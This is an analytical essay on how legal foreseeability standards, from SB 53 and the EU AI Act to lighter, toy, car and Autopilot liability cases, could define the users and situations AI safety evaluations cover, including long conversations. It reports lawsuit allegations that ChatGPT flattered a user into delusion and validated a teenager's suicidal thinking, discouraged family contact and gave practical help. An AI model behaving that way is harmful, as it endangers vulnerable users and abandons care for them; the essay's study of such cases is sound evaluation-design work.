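California also uses foreseeability in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious acts such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

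The harm in *Garcia* was arguably foreseeable, but it falls well outside this definition. Even if a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers in separate conversations, those deaths would probably not count as a single incident. Because the law's threshold depends on the number of victims and the size of the loss, evaluators have no reason under it to look at different kinds of user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York's wording is closer than California's to Cardozo's rule that a danger must be probable as well as possible. For catastrophic risks, California's looser wording is probably better, because a developer should test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon even if it thinks an attack is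 unlikely.

SB 53 leaves most decisions about testing to developers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it used none.

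### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, but its main testing duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system before putting it on the market. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

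Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. They judge this in view of the system's intended purpose, so a provider that describes its product as a tool for adults may have little to consider. Article 10 has a similar limit, because it requires test data to be sufficiently representative, particularly of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Only the rule on misuse would require the evaluation to cover a child who uses an adult product.

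Many chatbots fall outside these duties. In education, the high-risk category covers systems that decide admissions, assess students or watch for cheating in exams. A chatbot that only helps with homework probably does not qualify. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own compliance, although national authorities can investigate. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

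The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products, including software, marketed after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of its intended group of users. An injured child who was not an intended user would have to rely mainly on reasonably foreseeable use. The directive covers far more chatbots than Article 9 does, but it sets out no testing procedure and gives developers less guidance on what to test.

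### Proposals for courts and Congress

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that an American state could adopt. It would classify powerful AI models as products and list what courts would consider when deciding whether a model is defective. Under Section 7(d), testing before release must be "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" given the model's capabilities and foreseeable uses. Courts would consider, for example, whether the developer tested the model in high-risk fields where people would foreseeably use it, and whether the developer retested it after a material change. A separate provision covers processes for managing reasonably foreseeable misuse.

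Of these texts, this one uses foreseeability most directly to judge the scope of an evaluation, but it is vague about which people the evaluation must cover. It lists severe psychological harm among the harms to test for but doesn't mention children or other vulnerable users. A lawyer could argue that a reasonable scope includes them, but the developer would learn whether a court agreed only after someone had been hurt.

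Section 7(f) would help with the problem of missing tests that defeated Valentine. Developers would have to keep records of their testing for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the worst about the testing. The injured person would still have to show that a defect caused the injury, but would have less need to reconstruct what a missing test might have found. Under a comparable rule in the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

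Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. This would reduce the differences between states over whether a chatbot is a product, but courts would still judge a developer's testing case by case.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require chatbot companies to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, and to show reasonable care in advance by running evaluations and publishing the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. It cites an October 2026 review by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional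 to teenagers in crisis. Americans for Responsible Innovation believes OpenAI could probably have caught this under a duty of care. That seems plausible, since an outside group found the problem in the released product, but OpenAI might also have run the test and judged the result acceptable. Publishing the results would at least let others challenge that judgment.

### Closed lists and open standards

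New York has come closest to a closed list. A law signed on 28 October 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027 bans twelve "unsafe" features in companion chatbots used by minors. The text of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), does not define these features by foreseeability or require a risk assessment. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

| Law or proposal | People | Uses | Harms | Who checks |
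|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Children under 18 | A child's use of a companion chatbot | Four broad kinds | Auditors from 2029; prosecutors |
| New York's law | Minors under 18 | Conversations with a companion chatbot | Twelve banned features | The attorney general |
| SB 53 | Anyone, above a threshold | Development, storage, use and release of a powerful model | Mass casualties or very large property losses | Mainly the developer |
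| AI Act, Article 9 | Anyone affected, with attention to under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Mostly the provider; national authorities |
| EU liability directive | Any injured person | Reasonably foreseeable use | Injury, property damage and loss of data | A court, after the harm |
| Model bill | Any injured person | Foreseeable uses and misuse | Death, injury, severe psychological harm and major damage | A court, after the harm |

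Developers should know from a closed list what they have to test, and some of New York's items are specific enough for that. One bans a chatbot from using information about a minor's health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier. An evaluator can mention a health problem in one conversation and check the next day whether the chatbot brings it up, and a second evaluator would probably get the same result.

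Another item bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining how much praise is too much, so it is hard to test even though the list is closed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

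None of New York's twelve items covers the homework chatbot giving advice that leads a thirteen-year-old to mix dangerous cleaning products. The attorney general can add features by regulation, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so closing this gap would probably require a new law. Yet the same chatbot might break the law by calling itself the child's tutor, because one item bans any suggestion of a professional relationship with the user.

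Under Adam's Law, the danger from the fumes belongs in the risk assessment if it is reasonably foreseeable, even though it is not among the fourteen listed behaviours. This is the main advantage of an open standard, since legislators do not have to think of every danger. But an injured child can sue under the law only over certain safeguards, and the most relevant one requires the company to include protective features related to risks it has identified. If the company never identified the danger, the child would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, which the law preserves.

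Someone also has to turn an open standard into a list before anyone can test against it. Under Adam's Law, the company writes that list and has an interest in keeping it short. New York's legislature wrote its own list, which the public can read and criticise, but that list will be slower to change when children start using chatbots in new ways.

Combining a fixed list with a foreseeability standard seems better than relying on either alone. Legislators can list the people and harms that every developer must cover, then use foreseeability to require tests for other people and harms as evidence of new dangers appears. Adam's Law already does much of this for harms. It would do more for people if the legislature restored the age groups, developmental stages and known vulnerabilities from the June draft, because an auditor could then check whether a company had tested for each.

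## Listing the people who will foreseeably use or be affected by the system

Where a statute does not name the groups, a developer has to decide which people outside its intended market to include in its tests. American courts dealt with a similar problem in a series of lawsuits about fires that small children started with lighters made for adults.

### Children and lighters

On 10 October 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a disposable lighter from his stepfather's pocket and set fire to the bedding of eleven-month-old Zachary Griggs. Zachary survived with serious injuries. His parents sued the manufacturer, BIC, for not making the lighter childproof. For the purpose of seeking judgment without a trial, BIC accepted that such fires were foreseeable and that a childproof lighter was feasible.

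In *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), Third Circuit judges rejected the strict liability claim but revived the negligence claim. Pennsylvania's strict liability law at the time treated a product as defective only if it was unsafe for its intended use. The judges reasoned that an intended use implies an intended user. A three-year-old was not an intended user, so it made no difference to the strict liability claim that BIC could foresee the fire. Negligence law protects more people, including anyone a maker foreseeably exposes to an unreasonable risk.

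Government estimates suggested that this risk was unreasonable. Between 1980 and 1985, fires started by children playing with lighters killed an average of 120 people a year and injured at least 750. The fires cost 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold, when the average lighter cost less than a dollar.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003) ended the same way. A two-year-old had taken a lighter from his mother's handbag and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another of her children. The chief justice wrote that strict liability required a product to be safe only for its intended user. A lower court had objected that this would bring back the old rule that only buyers could sue, but he replied that any adult who borrowed the lighter would still be an intended user. By that reasoning, a chatbot's intended users include a man who uses his wife's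 account but not the couple's six-year-old.

The negligence claim could go to a jury. The court considered five factors in deciding whether the makers owed a duty, including the relationship between the parties and the foreseeability of the harm. The mother had a relationship with the makers because she had bought the lighter. The court was less sure that her children had one, but found that the other four factors were enough to establish a duty.

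The negligence half of *Phillips* is more useful than the strict liability half for setting a minimum scope, because it covers more people. Evaluators also should not treat the strict liability half as current law. Three justices agreed with the result but argued that Pennsylvania courts already used foreseeability in strict liability cases. The court later changed its approach, as the title of Duane Morris' *Pa. Supreme Court Adopts New Standards for Strict Liability Claims* indicates.

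In *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword, Inc.* (1998), the defendants argued that the risk-utility test applied only to products that malfunction, and that a lighter that produces a flame has worked properly. The Ohio Supreme Court disagreed, having already applied the test to a punch press that came down as designed when its operator accidentally stepped on the pedal. It also refused to exempt products meant for adults, since people commonly keep lighters at home and children can foreseeably get hold of them.

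A chatbot can also be dangerous without malfunctioning. A fasting plan that suits a healthy adult could seriously harm a thirteen-year-old with an eating disorder. An evaluator who checked the plan only for accuracy would miss the danger.

In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* (2007), a three-year-old had started a fire with a utility lighter, and her twin sister died. Although the Illinois Supreme Court classed the child as a reasonably foreseeable user, it based the consumer expectations test on what a typical adult buyer would expect. Adults know what a child might do with a lighter, so the lighter met their expectations and this part of the claim failed, but the risk-utility and negligence claims could continue. A chatbot might fail the same test, because a parent may not know that a friendly chatbot can encourage a delusion.

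Other courts have sided with manufacturers. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire listed several decisions holding that a manufacturer has no duty to make a product child-resistant if the product is intended only for adults. The Ohio Supreme Court acknowledged the split and attributed the contrary decisions to differences in state law. In Kentucky, for example, a lighter's danger did not make its manufacturer liable because the danger was obvious and unavoidable. That reasoning would help a chatbot developer less, since many of a chatbot's dangers are neither obvious nor unavoidable.

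The four lighter decisions described here settled only which claims could go forward, and none held a manufacturer liable. Still, a developer that sells across the United States cannot safely leave children out of its tests just because it designed the product for adults.

### The household as evidence

BIC had conceded foreseeability, so the judges in *Griggs* did not have to decide how a maker should have known about the children. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway, Incorporated* (1962) is more helpful on that question. A mother was polishing furniture in her baby's bedroom when she went next door for four or five minutes, leaving the polish on a bureau out of his reach. Her fourteen-month-old son pulled the cloth it stood on into his crib, drank a little of the polish and died two days later.

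The polish's makers argued that they were liable only for injuries from its intended use, which did not include drinking it. The court treated "intended use" as just a convenient way to apply reasonable foreseeability. A maker must anticipate the environment in which its product is normally used. The polish was used in homes, where people would naturally put it down near children, so a jury could find it foreseeable that "sooner or later some child would draw the fatal draught".

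The makers also knew of at least 32 cases of chemical pneumonia since 1953 in people who had swallowed the polish. Ten of them died, and at least seven of the 32 were infants. This evidence was stronger than an inference about homes, but it existed only because people had already been poisoned, whereas a maker can consider where its product will be used before selling any of it.

The label carried a warning in tiny print that the polish might be harmful if swallowed, "especially by children". The court upheld the jury's finding that the warning was inadequate. The warning also suggests that the makers had thought about children. A chatbot's terms of service can be similar evidence, because a developer that bars children probably expects some of them to try it.

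*Spruill* suggests that an evaluator can begin the list by writing down the places where people will use the system, then the people who are normally there. A general chatbot will be on family tablets and on phones that parents hand to their children. Very few children will come into contact with a coding assistant that works only inside a bank's private network. In *Moran v. Faberge*, a case about flammable cologne, a court likewise expected a maker to foresee what is normally present where people use its product.

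### Age labels on toys

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission bans toys for children under three if they contain parts small enough to choke on. A company can't avoid the ban just by printing "3+" on a teether, because under eCFR's *§ 1501.2 Scope* the manufacturer's stated intent counts only "if it is a reasonable one". Officials also consider how the company markets the product and whether people commonly recognise it as meant for children under three.

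CPSC's *Children's Products* takes a similar approach to products meant mainly for children twelve or younger. A label has to be reasonably consistent with how people can be expected to use the product. An ordinary pen is a general use product even though children write with it, but childish decoration could make it a children's product. Companies can use sales data, market analyses and focus groups to find out how consumers see a product, but the commission makes the final decision.

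CPSC also uses a non-binding staff guide to what children can do and enjoy at each age. Richards, Putnick and colleagues (2020) based the guide, *Age Determination Guidelines*, partly on researchers' observations of children playing with products. For example, toys with bright yellows and reds may suit a child of 12 to 18 months.

An evaluator could assess a chatbot in much the same way. Cartoon characters and help with primary-school subjects would point to young users regardless of the terms of service, and a voice mode would allow children who cannot yet read to use it.

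When a toy for children under three has no clear age label, or has the wrong one, CPSC staff apply the most demanding of the tests for that age range. Similarly, if a developer cannot say how old its users are, evaluators could default to including the youngest group that could plausibly use the system in their tests.

A label can also be too imprecise to exclude a child just outside its stated age range. In the Third Circuit's *Metzgar v. Playskool Inc* (1994), a fifteen-month-old choked to death on a wooden block from a box marked "Ages 1½–5". The trial judge held that the child was not an intended user. The appeal court was not convinced, because parents could reasonably have read the label as a guide to developmental stage rather than a strict age limit. It asked what an ordinary consumer would have understood the manufacturer to intend.

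The same judges warned against treating every foreseeable child as an intended user. Many useful products are dangerous in children's hands, and childproofing all of them would make some useless. This is a fair objection to redesigning every product for children, but a much weaker one to testing, because a developer can find out how a chatbot treats a ten-year-old without changing it for anyone else.

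The toy rules help expose unrealistic age labels, but they would make a poor minimum scope for AI evaluations because they have gaps that negligence law does not. The choking rule does not cover a product merely because small children can reach it in the house, as the child in *Spruill* reached the polish. Most general chatbots would probably count as general use products under CPSC's approach, and so fall outside the rule, even if millions of children used them.

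### What "13+" and "18+" are worth

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites 2026 figures from Common Sense Media showing that 86 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI, 24 per cent of them daily. The 86 per cent figure does not separate children under 13 from teenagers, but it sets a minimum for the share of the younger group who use or interact with AI.

If each year of age makes up an equal share of the children surveyed, those aged 13 to 17 are about 56 per cent of the total. Even if all of them used AI, the other 30 percentage points would have to come from children aged 9 to 12, who make up 44 per cent. On that assumption, at least 68 per cent of the younger group use or interact with AI. The same calculation gives a minimum of 75 per cent for those aged 13 to 17.

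With numbers like these, a sentence in the terms of service is poor evidence that children don't use the system. The figures do not show which chatbots children use, though, and "interact with AI" may include reading an automatic summary above some search results. A developer could raise these limits convincingly for a tax tool sold to accountants, but much less so for a popular general chatbot, especially if the company advertises help with schoolwork.

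An "18+" rule on a companion app may be even less reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, and notes that companions allowing romantic or sexual role play are popular with teenagers. If so, stricter rules at the largest companies could send more teenagers to apps that claim to have no teenage users.

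An age limit in the terms of service is evidence of whom the developer intended to use the system, which could matter in any state that still limits strict liability to intended users. The limit is more useful when the developer enforces it with an effective age check of the kind that Adam's Law encourages. Without such a check, it gives little information about who actually uses the system.

*When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) warns manufacturers that they cannot simply decide who their intended users are. Advertising that shows other people using a product can make those people foreseeable users. It suggests interviewing potential users or watching them use a prototype before the product is sold. AI developers can do both, and after release they can also look at support requests, app reviews and the ages that users mention in conversation.

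The magazine also warns that if a company lists a hazard in its risk assessment, an injured person might use the list as an admission that the hazard was foreseeable. But if the company leaves the hazard out, the same person can argue that the company ignored it, and the magazine advises including doubtful items. The decision to list children should be easy, because published surveys already give a developer constructive knowledge of them and leaving them out would conceal very little.

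### Adults the developer may overlook

A developer that accepts the evidence about children may still picture its adult users as healthy, fluent in English and living alone.

Lawsuits are one reason to add people in a mental-health crisis and people prone to delusion to the list. According to the complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, Jacob Irwin was a cybersecurity professional on the autism spectrum with no history of psychiatric incidents. He used ChatGPT for work for about two years. In spring 2025 he began discussing physics with it, and it praised his supposed discovery of faster-than-light travel. Over two days in May he sent it 1,460 messages. He spent a total of 63 days in hospital that summer, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

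Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. An evaluator who listed only people with a diagnosis would have included him but missed Irwin. The list should therefore also include people who seem well when they start using the system and become ill later.

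These are allegations, and neither lawsuit proves that ChatGPT caused the illness. They are better evidence that people in this condition use chatbots, which is what matters for a list of users. Irwin's mother wrote to OpenAI in July 2025, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* covered his story. Her letter gave the company notice, much as the earlier poisonings gave notice to the makers of the furniture polish.

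A developer may also have evidence about its users in its own systems. The complaint quotes a saved memory in which ChatGPT recorded that Irwin had experienced "a severe emotional low" and had kept inventing during a deep depression. Lighter manufacturers had no comparable record of their customers' lives. A developer that stores such details will struggle to argue that it could not have expected users in distress.

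Older people are foreseeable users of any product that a developer offers to adults in general, because an "18+" rule has no upper age limit. Account ages and market research can show how many older users there are, and a contract with a care home would leave no doubt that the developer should expect them. The more likely mistake is to assume that the evaluation suite covers older people because it includes "adults", when every simulated adult is about thirty.

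Many people with disabilities are intended users too. A developer that adds screen-reader support or voice control has designed part of its product for them, and requests for such features are further evidence that they use it. Irwin is autistic and the man in Carroll's report is disabled, but neither case establishes that disability made the harm more likely. An evaluator needs separate evidence of that link before designing tests around it.

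Speakers of less-served languages, for which developers have less training data and fewer safety tests, are often foreseeable users even when the developer doesn't intend to serve them. A company might advertise only in English while its model also replies in Yoruba. Cardozo inferred from the seats in Buick's car that it would carry passengers, and an evaluator can likewise infer Yoruba-speaking users from the model's ability to converse in Yoruba. Evaluators can test for this ability before release by writing to the model in each language. After release, the developer can record which languages users write in and which countries they write from.

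Bystanders do not use the system, so they will not appear in its account records or usage surveys. Zachary Griggs never touched the lighter that burned him, but the Third Circuit let his negligence claim continue because he was among the people the lighter foreseeably endangered. Irwin's complaint also describes danger to his family, alleging that he squeezed his mother tightly around the neck during one argument, although he had never been aggressive towards her before.

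Evaluators can identify people affected by someone else's use of the system from incident reports and lawsuits, but only after the event. They can identify them earlier from users' questions, as when a parent asks about a baby's fever, a carer asks about someone else's tablets, or an angry man asks where his former girlfriend now lives. Nearly everyone has relatives and neighbours, so this part of the list could grow without end unless the evaluator also decides how likely and how serious a harm must be. At least some simulated users need to ask on behalf of, or about, somebody else, because an evaluator who considers only how a reply affects the user will miss people like the baby.

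## Listing the foreseeable situations, including misuse and prolonged use

An evaluator who lists thirteen-year-olds as users must also decide which situations to test. Testing a chatbot on a single question about fractions gives almost no information about how it would respond to a child who has talked to it every night for three months and now says that nobody would miss her. Courts faced a similar problem with cars, which people buy for transport but also crash, drive too fast, and drive while looking for their phones.

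### Crashes and speeding

In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended use, even if the company could foresee them. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had accepted that argument in another case in 1966.

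The Eighth Circuit rejected the company's view of intended use in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*. Writing for the court, Gibson (1968) called that view "much too narrow and unrealistic" and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. He reasoned that because cars cannot be used without that risk, a maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the steering was defective. A later court, in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, called *Larsen* the landmark decision on injuries that a design makes worse.

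A homework chatbot is likewise not built for emotional crises, but if millions of teenagers use it, some of them will be in crisis on any given evening. *Larsen* also separates the cause of an accident from the cause of the injury. A chatbot's replies can deepen a user's despair even if the chatbot didn't cause it, so some tests should begin with the user already in distress.

Gibson agreed that a maker has no duty to design a foolproof car, "or even one that floats on water", so an evaluator can leave out some situations as too remote.

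A 1980 case from Louisiana concerned speeding. Shelby Leleux had bought a new Mercury Cougar that could exceed 100 miles per hour, fitted with tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested only for about 85. After a night of drinking, he drove it at 100 to 105 miles per hour for about six minutes. The tread came off a rear tyre and the car left the road, killing him and seriously injuring his passenger. Ford, which made the car, argued that driving at an illegal speed was misuse.

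Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company*, Reavley (1980) upheld the judgment against Ford. Ford had aimed the car at young drivers, and much of its appeal was its power, so Reavley thought speeds above 85 mph were "to be readily expected". As in *MacPherson*, the evidence of how people would use the car came from the car itself and how its maker sold it. A company that advertises a chatbot as an always-available friend and gives it a memory similarly invites long, intimate conversations.

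Goodyear had run some of these tyres at 95 to 100 miles per hour for half an hour, and about one in ten failed. Ford knew that the car could go faster than its tyres could safely handle. Its manual told owners that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether their car had them. The court found nothing wrong with the tyre by itself, but held Ford liable for fitting it to that car without an adequate warning. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could be in Ford's position if the model's developer had tested its safeguards only in short conversations.

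Louisiana has since narrowed its law. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the state's legislature adopted a standard of "reasonably anticipated use" to reduce the range of uses for which a manufacturer is responsible. Driving a fast car at high speed might also meet the narrower standard, but *LeBouef*'s broad definition of normal use is no longer current law in Louisiana. The definition is still a sensible guide for planning tests, since adding a test usually costs much less than paying damages or redesigning a product.

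### Toy tests for use and abuse

Toy regulators have written laboratory procedures that simulate "normal and reasonably foreseeable use, damage, or abuse". In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1500.51 Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys* covers toys for children of 18 months or less. Section 1500.52, which has the same title, covers toys for children over 18 and up to 36 months, and § 1500.53 covers toys for older children.

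| Test | 18 months or less | Over 18 to 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Drops onto a tiled concrete floor | 10 from 4.5 feet | 4 from 3 feet |
| Bite | 25 pounds | 50 pounds |
| Twist | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds |
| Pull | 10 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Compression | 20 pounds | 25 pounds |

The forces used in the tests rise with the child's age, but toys for the youngest children must survive more drops from a greater height. The regulations do not explain why, though babies do throw things from high chairs and adults' arms. A laboratory that assumed the older children's tests were harder, and used only those, would miss a danger to babies. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by assuming that a chatbot that is safe in a teenager's long emotional conversations is also safe for a seven-year-old who asks it a question and believes everything it says.

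The order of the tests also matters, because twisting a toy may loosen an eye that then comes off when a child pulls it. Laboratories therefore do the pull test on the same toy they have just twisted. They also examine the toy after every drop. An evaluator can do the same with a conversation by scoring each reply and letting the pressure build, instead of starting afresh with every question.

If a laboratory can apply a test to a part of a toy in more than one way, the general rules in § 1500.50 of the 2021 Code of Federal Regulations require the way that produces the most severe conditions. This rule would be harder to follow for a chatbot. A technician can find the weakest direction in which to pull a toy's arm by trying a few, whereas an evaluator may need thousands of conversations to find the worst way of leading up to a question. Evaluators also have no agreed equivalent of a toy test's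 ten drops from 4.5 feet, so one could claim to have tested "prolonged use" after a conversation of twenty messages and another after two thousand.

### Drivers who trusted Autopilot

Neither Larsen's collision nor Leleux's speeding came from trusting a machine too much. *Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to AI in this respect.

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to make the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo easier. Its Autopilot system kept the car in its lane and at a set speed, but the manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". On 25 April, McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane country road at 62 miles per hour, with his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing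 beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. A strikeout turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, but he often restored it by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes how other owners went further, sharing tricks for fooling the sensor that checked for hands on the wheel, such as wedging an orange in the wheel.

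In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he had ignored or overridden every safety feature, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that no car can be foolproof. Tesla added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that holding it liable would discourage companies from offering such features. The plaintiffs replied that McGee's carelessness was a predictable result of a system that made drivers complacent. In June 2025, the judge ruled that a jury could reasonably accept the plaintiffs' argument.

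In August the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025) reports. Tesla was ordered to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber has urged the court to vacate the verdict, as have the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An evaluator should therefore treat the case as evidence of what one jury accepted, not as settled law.

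Tesla's argument about emboldened drivers is serious, and it also applies to chatbots, since a health chatbot that leads a few people to skip the doctor may prompt many more to see one in time. But the argument concerns whether, and on what terms, Tesla should have released the feature. A company cannot weigh the harm from a careless minority against the benefit to everyone else unless it has tested how that minority behaves. Tesla had some idea of how many people misunderstood the system, because in a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

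The weakest part of the case against Tesla was causation. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. A chatbot developer can get that kind of evidence before release by giving the same task to people with and without a feature and recording how often they check the answers.

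McGee's strikeouts are also a reason to test warnings after people have grown used to them. A user may read a chatbot's crisis message the first time it appears, but an evaluator should also find out what happens the twenty-third time. The evaluator should also check whether the user can get rid of the message by opening a new chat, much as McGee put his car in park and drove off again.

### Raine v. OpenAI

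Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Over the next few months he confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents are suing OpenAI for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him practical help. These allegations have not been proved at trial.

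The parents' lawyers call the death the predictable result of design choices, "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case." They list a memory that stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to agree with the user, a push to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability. The case depends at least as much on the situation, a long and increasingly dark conversation with a system that stored details about him, as on the argument that OpenAI should have expected sixteen-year-old users.

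By their figures, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes further allegations from the original complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of the messages a week for self-harm in December and more than twenty a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was sixteen. If those allegations are true, OpenAI had a record of the growing danger, as Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts.

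The parents also say OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for prolonged conversations but evaluated its safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, and claim only that the card "suggests" it. OpenAI may have run longer tests without publishing them, but if so, it would have good reason to produce them in court.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while not encouraging self-harm. Such an instruction is defensible, because an abrupt refusal may leave a desperate person feeling worse. But once a model is instructed to continue the conversation, its two-hundredth reply is as much a part of the design as its first, and a test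 that stops after one reply can't check how the model behaves later on.

After news of the lawsuit broke, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This makes it very hard for any chatbot developer to call the problem unforeseeable after August 2025. The statement does not establish what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, but under constructive knowledge a court would also ask what reasonable testing would have revealed by then.

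OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam misused the product and broke its terms of use, but neither is a strong reason to leave such use out of testing. A person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of use. Leleux broke the speed limit and McGee ignored his manual, and the courts still allowed liability based on what Ford and Tesla should have expected. The EU's AI Act likewise defines foreseeable misuse by ordinary human behaviour, not by what the provider permits.

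Misuse could still lead a jury to reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, as the *Benavides* jury did for Tesla, or to decide that something other than ChatGPT caused the death. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if it could show that it had tested long conversations with distressed teenagers, and that its safeguards failed only after unusual efforts to get round them. A developer that had not tested such conversations would not have this evidence.

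### Single prompts and whole conversations

In a single-prompt test, the evaluator sends one request, scores the reply and starts again with an empty conversation. The scores estimate how often the model handles a first message badly. In a multi-turn evaluation, the model receives each new message together with the conversation so far, so earlier replies can affect later ones.

Long conversations are riskier even if the model doesn't get worse as they go on. Suppose it gives a dangerous reply to a proportion *p* of risky messages, and a user sends *n* of them. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 200 would score 99.5 per cent on a single-prompt test, but someone who sent it 100 risky messages would have about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous reply, rising to about 78 per cent after 300.

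In practice, a model's later replies depend on its earlier ones. A model that has spent an hour agreeing with someone may be more likely to agree with the next thing they say. A single-prompt test cannot detect this, so an evaluator has to ask the same question at the start of one conversation and near the end of a long one, then compare the answers.

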